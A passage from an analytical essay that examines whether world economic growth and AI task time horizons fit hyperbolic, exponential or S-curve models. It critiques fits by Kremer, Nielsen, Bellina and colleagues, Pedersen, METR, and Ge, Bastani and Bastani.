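A modest error in one population estimate can create or remove the acceleration. In Kremer's series, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in year 1 and 360 million in 1300, so average growth is faster in the second period. The two rates would be equal if the population in year 1 were 214 million, about a quarter more than Kremer's figure. Yakovenko's fit gives 190 million.

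A direct search for jumps has the same weakness. On a hyperbola with r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so output could not double in 1,000 years unless it had already doubled in about 2,000. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, looked for violations of a looser rule, which allows a doubling to be up to four times as fast as the fastest one before it. The group found two apparent violations. In the first, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. This looks like one of Hanson's steps, but it falls in the period whose data Garfinkel traced to a single paragraph.

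If past growth followed a single hyperbola, fits to different periods should also give roughly the same pole. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds poles between 1700 and 2000 using data for the first five centuries CE, around 2100 using the next five, and in the late 20th century using data for 1300 to 1950. The dates vary with no steady trend, which could mean separate regimes or just bad data.

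Garfinkel fitted a growth rate proportional to N^b to the population estimates up to 1700. His confidence interval for b, about −0.2 to 0.5, excludes Kremer's equation (b = 1) by a wide margin but includes steady growth (b = 0) and many curves with a pole. Roodman replied that b = 1 is the wrong value to test, because any b above zero gives a pole. Garfinkel accepted this, but thinks the data are too unreliable to conclude much from the regression.

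Garfinkel also examined archaeological datasets that economists had apparently not analysed before. Some use counts of radiocarbon-dated remains to roughly estimate population. These counts often surge within a particular region, and archaeologists tend to link the surge to the start of intensive farming there. Garfinkel considers the better datasets weak evidence against a hyperbola, but sees a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon counts provide almost no evidence either way. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on the review, trusts them even less, because changes in how people live also affect what remains they leave.

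Christiano still favours continuous acceleration. It needs fewer constants than three exponentials and fits much better after 1500, when the data are most reliable. He also thinks a jump is less likely if the Industrial Revolution had many causes, because they would all have had to change at about the same time.

Garfinkel answers that one change can cause the next. In economic historian Robert Allen's account, growing trade raised wages in England. High wages and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines worth inventing, which made research more profitable. Garfinkel adds that some of the population growth after 1500 probably came from a one-off event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

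Even if we set aside the weakest figures, we can be confident that growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and fairly confident that farmers multiplied faster than hunter-gatherers. Both a single accelerating curve and a series of separate regimes predict this. Reliable data from the millennia in between could distinguish the two, but the figures we have for that period are mostly guesses. Christiano's argument from simplicity is a reasonable way to choose a provisional model, but it cannot replace the missing data.

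Garfinkel doubts that earlier growth was cleanly exponential. He thinks it was probably irregular, with a rough upper limit on how fast each kind of society could grow. This view gives less reason to expect another acceleration than a hyperbola does, but it doesn't make one unlikely. Growth has jumped twice, so he thinks a simple extrapolation gives better than even odds of at least one more jump.

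### Nielsen's case against separate regimes

Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, rejects any division into regimes. He mainly criticizes Oded Galor's unified growth theory, which divides economic history into three regimes, with different mechanisms for slow and fast growth. Nielsen argues that the apparent explosion is an illusion. On an ordinary graph, a hyperbola looks flat for centuries and then nearly vertical, but the apparent turning point depends on the scale. On a plot of one divided by population, like Yakovenko's, the same curve is a straight line, and Nielsen asks which point on it could mark the start of an explosion.

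He is right that a bend on an ordinary graph does not prove that anything changed. But the straight line comes from his equation, and the data may or may not follow it. His graph also makes modern changes hard to see. In Kremer's series, one divided by population falls by more than 70% between year 1 and 1700, so the Industrial Revolution appears only in the bottom three-tenths of the graph.

Nielsen says growth was hyperbolic for two million years, until about 1950. But the hyperbola he fits to CE population gives about 19 million people in 10,000 BCE, compared with Kremer's figure of 4 million, and 117,000 people two million years ago, compared with Hanson's figure of 10,000. Nielsen's claim can therefore hold only if hyperbolas with different constants cover different periods. Joining hyperbolas this way, as Yakovenko also does, produces a sequence of regimes, even if growth accelerates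 within each one.

Another problem is that the constants in his equation for output put the pole in 1979. He says that output has moved onto a slower path that remains close to the old hyperbola, but after 1979 the hyperbola has no meaningful value to compare output with. Even a perfect fit would not show that one mechanism operated throughout, because a chain of exponentials can also follow a hyperbola closely.

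### Dates from lists of milestones

Some authors look for acceleration in lists of turning points instead of in population or output. Bellina and colleagues reproduce two such lists. One has 27 milestones and goes back to Modis and Kurzweil. The other, by Alexander Panov, has 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

To get a date from a list, an author measures the gaps between successive milestones and plots them against time. If the gaps shrink in proportion to the time left before some date, they lie on a straight line that reaches zero on that date. One divided by the gap gives the number of milestones per year, which follows a hyperbola with a pole at the same date. The 2029 pole for the first list comes from an earlier fit of this kind. Bellina and colleagues quote that fit, along with one that puts the pole for Panov's list in 2027. In both fits, each gap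 is about half the time left before the pole.

An author can produce such a pole without any acceleration in history. Suppose that someone chooses events spaced evenly in the logarithm of time before the day of writing:

| Years before the author writes | Years until the next event on the list |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |

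The last event on the list is ten years before the author writes. Each gap between events is 90% of the time from the earlier event to the day of writing, so the line reaches zero on exactly that day. An author in 1500 who chose events the same way would find a pole in 1500. Choosing one event from each tenfold stretch of time would produce this table even if equally important events had happened every year for a million years.

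Sandberg notes that recent events are better documented, so real lists are likely to follow this pattern to some extent. Their poles tend to fall somewhat after the lists were written, perhaps because authors hesitate to call anything very recent a turning point. The last entries in the Modis and Kurzweil list are 225, 100, 50 and 5 years before the present. If each entry continued to be about half as old as the one before, there would be another at about 25 years. Leaving it out lengthens the final gap and moves the pole later.

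Bellina and colleagues refitted both lists and got poles in 2058 ± 18 years for the first and 2016 ± 3 years for the second. The second date had already passed when their paper appeared. Their method requires the line to pass exactly through the last gap. For the first list, this gap runs from 1970 to 2015, and each year added to it delays the pole by about two years.

Those two dates look wrong. The 1970 entry covers the structure of DNA, the transistor and the start of the Cold War, all from around 1950. Most likely, the original list counted years back from 2000, and Bellina and colleagues counted the same numbers back from 2020. If so, correcting the mistake moves their pole from 2058 to 2038.

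They conclude that a reliable date is almost impossible to get. When time advances in steps, their model puts the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065, so nothing special happens as it passes the pole. They also warn against being impressed by dates that seem to come true. A fit to income per head once gave a pole in 2005, close to the 2008 financial crisis, but they regard the match as essentially a coincidence. Major crises are frequent enough that many poles will land near one.

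A narrow interval does not guarantee accuracy either. Bellina and colleagues put the pole for world population in 2084, with an error of only 0.6 years. The same fit implies that population should now be growing by about 120 million people a year, but they give the actual increase from 2020 to 2023 as about 75 million a year. Like Roodman's margin, the interval depends on the equation being right, and the equation already overstates annual growth by more than half.

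Modis, who later published a chapter called *Why the singularity cannot happen*, prefers an S-curve that is now near its middle. His curve and the hyperbola predict different dates for the milestones after the internet in 1995, the last entry on the list. The hyperbola with a pole in 2029 puts the next four in 2012, 2020, 2024 and August 2026. Near the middle of an S-curve, the gaps between milestones stop shrinking, and another gap of about 45 years would put the next milestone around 2040.

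If the hyperbola were right, four more turning points comparable with the Industrial Revolution or the discovery of nuclear energy would have happened by now. That seems like too many, which favours Modis. But a determined defender of the hyperbola could probably name four candidates, because the list has no rule for deciding what counts as a turning point.

### Whether independent lists agree

The best argument for taking these poles seriously is that lists by different people give almost the same date, with the poles from the earlier fits only two years apart. Bellina and colleagues also estimate the share of possible combinations of earlier innovations that produces a new milestone as 0.67 for one list and 0.84 for the other. They take these values to suggest a similar underlying process.

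However, the lists are not very independent. At least 16 of Panov's 20 entries have a close counterpart in the other list, including the Cambrian explosion, the first stone tools, farming, writing, the fall of Rome and the Industrial Revolution. Both lists date from around the early 2000s. Two authors who learned much the same history and divide it more finely as it approaches their own time should get similar poles whether or not history is accelerating.

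The agreement also depends on how the lines are fitted. The two new poles are 42 years apart, and their error ranges do not overlap. Even if we correct the dates in the first list, they are still 22 years apart.

A list compiled in another century would be a better test. The pole of a list from 1800, for example, should fall in the early 19th century if poles come from the way authors divide up the past, but in the 2020s if milestones really are accelerating towards that decade.

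## How early can data reveal where an asymptote lies?

Modis inferred a ceiling from much the same milestones that other authors used to calculate a pole. Such disagreements are common because the early part of a growth curve is compatible with many different endings.

Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve and grows by 10% a year while it is small. At level A its growth rate is 10% × (1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. At level 5, the quantity grows by 9.5% a year if the ceiling is 100 and by 9.95% if it is 1,000. A tenfold difference in the ceiling therefore changes the growth rate by only 0.45 percentage points. If we measure the level each year to within 1%, the growth rate calculated from two successive measurements has an error of about 1.4 percentage points, about three times that difference.

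Taking more measurements is of limited help because we don't know the initial growth rate either. If the quantity with the higher ceiling starts out growing by 9.8% a year instead of 10%, both quantities reach level 5 after 16.5 years and never differ by more than 0.8% before then.

| Year | Level with a ceiling of 100 | Level with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.65 |
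| 20 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 17 | 18 |
| 40 | 36 | 48 |
| 50 | 60 | 117 |
| 60 | 80 | 261 |

### Why the inflection point matters

Rearranging the growth equation gives the ceiling as K = A/(1 − h/g), where g is the initial growth rate and h is the growth rate at level A. Suppose g is 10%, the true ceiling is 100, and our measurement of h is off by up to 0.2 percentage points. At level 5, the calculated ceiling could be anywhere from 71 to 167. At level 50, the inflection point, the same error gives a ceiling between 96 and 104. The estimate improves because the growth rate has halved by then, so the error in h is small compared with the slowdown.

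*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes sigmoid growth using a growth term, which sets the initial rate, and a damping term, which slows growth near the ceiling. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth term and very little about the damping term. After the inflection point, the data determine the ceiling well but the initial rate poorly.

If the curve is logistic, three error-free early measurements are enough to determine the ceiling. In practice, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the observations come only from the early and middle parts of the curve.

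If the curve might not be logistic, even perfect measurements can fail to reveal the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of growth that is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and then slows, so the curve before that point is the same for every ceiling. They also simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Case numbers in the two epidemics were identical for 18 days and then diverged widely. Sales of a new product can behave the same way if its first buyers differ from the people who have not bought it yet.

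In another simulation, they took five measurements leading up to the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added random errors, and estimated the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 if they already knew the growth rate. They conclude that knowing the growth rate helps, and it did remove most of the bias. But it also made the estimates more scattered, so the typical error of a single estimate hardly changed. Both averages also look better than they should, because the method started by assuming that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and that range is centered on the true ceiling.

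In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Alain Debecker and Modis used some 35,000 fits to simulated data to measure how the error in the ceiling depends on the share of the curve observed. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence. This rule is hard to apply to a forecast, because we can't tell whether we have seen half of the curve without knowing the ceiling. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, mentions a stricter view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the midpoint.

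Estimated ceilings also tend to be too low. Drawing on more than 15,000 of his own fits, Modis (2007) reports in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. He compensates by making several fits and keeping the highest ceiling, but his forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues find that fits made before the inflection point tend to place it close to the present, which on a logistic curve puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. They recommend treating such an estimate as a lower bound.

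Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 predicted that Covid-19 would peak that October after 14 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 the recorded total was at least ten times as high.

Knowledge from outside the series can improve on estimates from early data. A disease cannot infect more people than there are. In a simple model with random mixing, new infections start to fall once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at first. If R₀ is between 2 and 4, that share is between 50% and 75%, a much narrower range than early case numbers can give. However, R₀ is also uncertain early in an outbreak of a new disease.

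### Air speed: several ceilings in one trend

Even a correctly estimated ceiling may apply to only one technology. Modis describes S-curves as cascading, with a new one starting as the old one fills up, so that the total keeps rising. The air speed record followed this pattern for about sixty years. These are some of the official records:

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
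| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston engine and propeller | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston engine and propeller | 204 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston engine and propeller | 429 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet with afterburner | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet working partly as a ramjet | 3,332 |
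| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet working partly as a ramjet | 3,530 |

Propellers have a speed limit because shock waves form on them as they approach the speed of sound. The fastest piston-engined aircraft in level flight reached 855 km/h in 2017, only 13% more than the 1939 record. The first jet flew four months after that 1939 record, so someone who fitted an S-curve to the records at the time could have estimated the limit for propeller aircraft correctly but mistaken it for the limit for all aircraft.

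Turbojets also had a speed limit. The core of the original engine for the SR-71 would have produced no thrust at about two and a half times the speed of sound. The engineers raised this limit by routing some of the air around the core, which made the engine work more like a ramjet, where the aircraft's speed compresses the air. The next limit was heat, because the manufacturer would not guarantee the engines above 427°C at the front of the compressor, according to 19FortyFive's *Record Smasher*. General Aviation News (2016) reports that the engine temperature approached this figure on the record flight.

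The airspeed record rose 3.7-fold from 1913 to 1939 and 4.4-fold from 1939 to 1965, so growth did not slow when aircraft passed the propeller's speed limit. The record has risen by 6% since 1965, with no increase since 1976. If the trend from 1913 to 1965 had continued, the record would now be over 90,000 km/h, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the end of the trend to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop the next technology. Faster engines were possible. A rocket plane, which does not count for this record, had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed aircraft with a more advanced kind of ramjet flew at about 10,900 km/h in 2004. An engineer could have estimated each engine's limit in advance, but predicting when the whole trend would stop also required judging what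 governments would pay for.

### Ceilings that forecasters called too early

Alexander lists three cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten and it did not. In one, a Wharton team fitted an S-curve to AI capabilities early in 2026, shortly before a new model exceeded it. The other two concern solar power and birth rates.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes scenarios for the world's energy supply each year. In its main 2018 scenario, yearly additions of solar capacity fell steadily to 90 gigawatts (GW) in 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By the agency's own count, the world added 634 GW in 2025, about seven times as much. The agency had made the same mistake for years. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* reports that it raised its starting point to match the latest figures and then kept additions roughly constant.

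Constant additions mean that total capacity grows in a straight line, as it does around the inflection point of an S-curve. The agency was therefore placing the inflection point in the present every year. Fitted S-curves tend to do the same, although the agency used a model of the energy system instead. Its scenarios assume particular policies, so they are closer to projections than to forecasts. A policy assumption can explain a miss in one year, but not why the agency kept missing in the same way.

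Solar deployment is no longer growing at the same rate, contrary to what Alexander writes. Growth in yearly additions slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to SolarPower Europe, an industry association quoted in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026) reports that the IEA expects additions to fall 14% in 2026, to 547 GW. The main cause is that China now makes solar producers sell their power at market prices.

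This time some forecasters were too optimistic. Early in 2025 the research company BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of solar additions in 2026. It had cut that forecast to 584 GW by October 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), and to 556 GW by the end of November.

It is too early to tell whether solar has passed its inflection point. For 2030, the IEA expects 632 GW of additions, almost exactly the 2025 figure, while SolarPower Europe expects 864 GW. The IEA's forecast is flat, like the earlier forecasts that failed, but more evidence now supports it. BloombergNEF finds that several large markets are becoming saturated and that solar plants there have to switch off for more hours.

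The asymptote for birth rates is a floor. Alexander describes how each new United Nations projection for countries with steadily falling birth rates shows the fall levelling off soon, but the rate then keeps falling. A floor must exist, since births cannot go below zero, but we can't infer from that whether a country will level off at 1.5 children per woman or at 0.7. South Korea's rate may have stopped falling in 2025, while Chile's and Colombia's are still falling.

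These cases show that experts can predict a ceiling too early several times in a row, but they don't show how often this happens, because Alexander chose them for that error. Someone collecting examples of the opposite mistake could start with von Foerster's population curve and the air speed record.

### Looking for a pole in five AI series

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, published a half-joking calculation of when AI progress will become infinite, complete with a countdown in milliseconds. He used five series:

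- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge;
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys from an AI model;
- the time between releases of leading models;
- the share of code written by Copilot, an AI programming assistant;
- the number of AI papers in the past year that mention "emergence", the appearance of unexpected abilities.

He fitted each series with the curve k/(T − t) + c, where T is the date of the pole and k and c set the scale and starting level. He tried successive values of T and looked for the best fit. This form fixes the returns exponent at 2, and a different exponent would give a different date.

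When all five series had to share one asymptote date, the best fit was always at the latest date he allowed. He then fitted each series separately. Only the series on papers about emergence had a finite best date, in 2034. For three of the others, the fit kept improving up to the edge of the search range. The Copilot series has only two points, so a curve with any asymptote date fits it perfectly.

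The fitted date of the asymptote moves to the edge of the search range because a hyperbola far from its pole is almost straight. Suppose we have ten years of data and choose k and c so that the hyperbola starts and ends at the same levels as a straight line. The table shows the gap between the hyperbola and the line halfway through the ten years.

| Years from the last observation to the pole | Gap at the midpoint, as a share of the total rise |
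|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 90 | 2.6% |
| 990 | 0.25% |

If each measurement has an error of 5% of the total rise, we can hardly distinguish a pole 90 years away from one 990 years away, or from no pole at all. If the data follow a straight line or bend slightly downwards, each later date for the pole fits a little better than the one before, so the best fit is always the latest date the search allows.

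Steady exponential growth also produces a finite best-fit date for a pole, so such a date is not evidence that a pole exists. For example, a quantity that doubles every five years might grow from 100 in year 0 to 200 in year 5 and 400 in year 10. The curve 6,000/(20 − t) − 200 passes through all three points and has a pole in year 20. In year 15, the quantity reaches 800, but the curve gives 1,000. Refitting the curve to the last three points moves the pole to year 25. With each refit, the pole stays ten years ahead of the latest observation for as long as the doubling continues. A pole that recedes like this is a sign of exponential growth. If the growth were truly hyperbolic, the fitted date would stay the same, apart from errors in the data.

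Pedersen compared his hyperbola with a straight line but not with an exponential. The number of papers about emergence may have been growing exponentially, and if so, the projected date of 2034 will move later as more data arrive. He also picked the one series out of five that bent upwards, which makes it more likely that the bend is due to chance.

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The constant rate does not follow from his fits. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth, and MMLU scores cannot have a pole because they cannot exceed 100%. Pedersen acknowledges most of these weaknesses. After a reader found errors in three of his MMLU scores, he corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because the MMLU series had never influenced the date.

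### How long should an unexplained trend last?

If the data cannot reveal where a trend ends, we can still ask how long trends last in general. Alexander thinks it is best to understand the process behind the trend. For someone who doesn't understand it, he recommends Lindy's law, which says to expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, so under this rule it would be expected to last another seven years. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

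He gets this figure from a Pareto distribution, and admits that he isn't sure what that means for AI. But the same figure follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend has lasted a years and ends within the next x years, then we are in the last x/(a + x) of its life. The chance of that is x/(a + x). For a trend that has lasted 7 years, the chance that it ends within the next 2 is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

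| The trend ends within | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5% |
| 2 years | 22% |
| 7 years | 50% |
| 21 years | 75% |
| 63 years | 90% |

For a trend that has lasted seven years, the rule gives a median of seven more years. The average is infinite because very long trends are likely enough to push it up without limit. The forecast is also very vague, with a central 90% range from about four months to 133 years. The rule covers any change in the trend, so the 22% chance includes the possibility that progress speeds up.

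The result depends on the date from which we count. Alexander mentions that AI had been improving dramatically since 2017, and counting from then would lower the chance to 2 in 11, or 18%. Someone who thinks the trend last changed two years ago would get 50%.

Assuming a random moment is reasonable in his example of a tourist walking past a geyser, because the tourist's arrival has nothing to do with the eruptions. If the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, the chance of an eruption within the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. Sandberg and colleagues warn against applying the same reasoning to the level of an S-curve instead of its duration. A quantity on an S-curve spends most of its time near zero or near the ceiling, so a random moment is unlikely to find it halfway up.

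Forecasters also differ from the tourist because a trend attracts more of them as it grows. Suppose that a trend lasts nine years and the number of people writing about it doubles every two years. More than half of the writing about it then appears in its last two years. If all these writers predicted that the trend would continue for at least two more years, most of them would be wrong, although under the rule such a prediction has a 78% chance of being right when made after seven years. Correcting for this raises the chance that the trend will end within two years above 22%, by an amount that depends on how fast interest has grown.

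In 1960, for example, von Foerster's group believed that their equation had held for 1,960 years, so the rule would have given it a 0.5% chance of failing within ten years. Population growth began to slow within that time. This might have been bad luck, but 1960 was hardly a random moment, since they wrote about population when it was growing faster than ever before.

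## Do AI time horizons follow an exponential, an S-curve or a vertical asymptote?

Forecasters have fitted an exponential, an S-curve and a hyperbola to the same small set of AI time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. The three curves look much alike up to late 2025. After that, the S-curve levels off at a few hours, the exponential reaches a working month at the end of 2027, and the hyperbola becomes infinite, in some versions before the end of 2026.

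### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timing and relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

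The next step is to fit a curve to the passes and fails. If t is the human time for a task, METR assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β are constants for each system. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β says how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β). METR's page gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If its β were 1, it would pass 80% of 34-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks. In practice, success is more lumpy. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passes about a third, always fails another third, and is inconsistent on the rest.

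The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long a system can work alone. When AI systems succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading systems, mostly as quoted by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-5's value is higher here because METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026.

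| System | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Using the larger suite, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

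Both a hyperbola and an exponential that switched to a faster rate around 2024 would produce a doubling time that shrinks when we drop the older data. They imply very different futures, and we could distinguish them only with the newest and longest time horizons.

### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

METR also measures those horizons least reliably. To locate h, it needs both tasks that a system usually fails and tasks that the system usually passes, and the best systems now pass some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or longer. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

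The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5, released six months earlier, had a horizon of three hours. If we treat that figure as exact, the central estimate for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of three months. The bottom of the interval implies more than seven months, in line with the trend since 2019, and the top implies six weeks. The measurement is therefore consistent with both an unchanged exponential and a curve close to a vertical asymptote. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact.

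A research note by METR (2026) tests how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on choices made in the analysis:

- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available lowers it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.
- Other reasonable formulas for the success curve lower it by up to 35%.
- Correcting for errors in the human times might lower it by around 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% cut is possible.

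The formula can even give a system a lower horizon for doing better. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people only a few minutes. When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as passes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Most of these alternatives lower the newest horizons more than the older ones, which reduces the apparent acceleration. None of them moves the estimate outside the confidence interval, which is wide mainly because so few tasks are long.

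Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The update finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while systems do worse on tasks that need judgement.

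### An S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the data support levelling off about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 systems that had set a record at release, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

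On a logistic curve, the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point. METR estimated time horizons of about two hours for the leading systems of April and August 2025, so this fit implies a ceiling of around four hours. METR had already estimated about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which is missing from the paper's data, and it estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 less than two weeks after the paper appeared. METR's larger task suite accounts for part of the gap, since it also raised GPT-5's horizon by about a third. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it a little above five hours, less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6.

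The simple S-curve therefore failed almost at once, in the way that the previous section would lead us to expect, with its inflection point placed close to the present and its ceiling too low. But Ge and colleagues also have a second model, which can survive these measurements better. It splits an AI system's capability into two parts. One is the base model, which improves with more data and computing power. The other is reasoning, the training of models to work through a problem in steps, which began with o1 in late 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the horizon is proportional to

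base × (1 + γ × reasoning)

where γ is a constant. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models were already slowing when reasoning arrived and kept the total growing. Without another advance of the same size, the horizon levels off. The model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

The paper supports the general idea with a theorem about the product of k S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, at dates α, 2α and so on up to kα. The product first grows exponentially, at k times the growth rate of a single component, and after the last inflection point it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, growth slows in stages. If three components each grow at a continuous rate of 30% a year while small, their product starts at 90% a year,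 drops to about 60% once the first component has levelled off, then to 30%, then to zero.

So a product of this kind can look exponential for a while, but its growth rate never rises. The growth rate in METR's series has risen, because the doubling time has become shorter. The fitted model's growth rate can rise too, because its second factor, 1 + γ × reasoning, equals 1 before reasoning exists and so doesn't affect early growth. This makes the fitted model more plausible than the theorem's model, but it also means the theorem doesn't apply to it.

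Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge most of the weaknesses. They have not shown that capabilities multiply, they divide AI progress into only two parts, and they judge every curve on the data used to fit it. They also call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

In their comparison, the simple S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is unfair to the exponential, as they acknowledge, because it scores both curves on the horizon itself. They fitted the S-curve to minimise the squared error in the horizon, whereas METR fitted its exponential to minimise the error in the logarithm of the horizon.

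The choice of which error to minimise strongly affects the fit. Suppose a curve predicts a horizon of 4 minutes for a system whose actual horizon is 2 minutes, and 140 minutes for one whose actual horizon is 160. In minutes, the second error is ten times as large as the first, and its square is a hundred times as large. In logarithms, the first error is a whole doubling and the second only a fifth of one. A fit to raw values therefore mostly follows the last few systems and nearly ignores everything before 2024, while a fit to logarithms gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5.

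Logarithms suit these data better because METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, whether the horizon is a minute or an hour. The choice of logarithms probably explains why METR's own logistic fit, which Ge and colleagues mention, put the inflection point far in the future.

### A hyperbola with three dates

The same mistake had produced a pole six months earlier. In August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, a forecaster posted an online analysis that fitted hyperbolas of the form C/(T − t)^q to METR's horizons. He was looking for a pole because quantities in physics often follow such a curve near a phase transition. His fits had much smaller errors than an exponential, and put the pole on these dates:

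| Power q | Date of the pole | Time from a one-month horizon to the pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | about 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

He preferred powers up to 3 because physical systems usually have powers of about that size, and because a system able to do a month's work should be within a few months of doing any task. He meant that at the pole AI would be able to do whatever a professional software engineer can, not that it would be superintelligent.

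A reader who checked the code found that it fitted the hyperbolas to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared errors on the raw horizons. When he fitted both to the raw horizons, the total error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2. His earlier check gave 0.141 for the hyperbola, which was still worse than the exponential. When he fitted both to the logarithms, the hyperbola did much worse than the exponential. The forecaster agreed and corrected his post.

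The original results were also evidence against a nearby pole. The fit kept improving as q increased, all the way to 40, and a hyperbola with a large q is almost an exponential, as Moravec's version of the equation showed. The dates in the table also get later by about 195 days for each step in q, because a hyperbola with a higher power needs a proportionally more distant pole to match the growth rate of 2025. With q = 40 the pole would be in about 2046.

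The correction removed the evidence for a vertical asymptote but did not prove that growth is exponential. The reader noted that a double exponential and an S-curve fit the points about as well but imply very different future horizons. The corrected exponential also did not forecast especially well. The next table extends three of the August 2025 curves from GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

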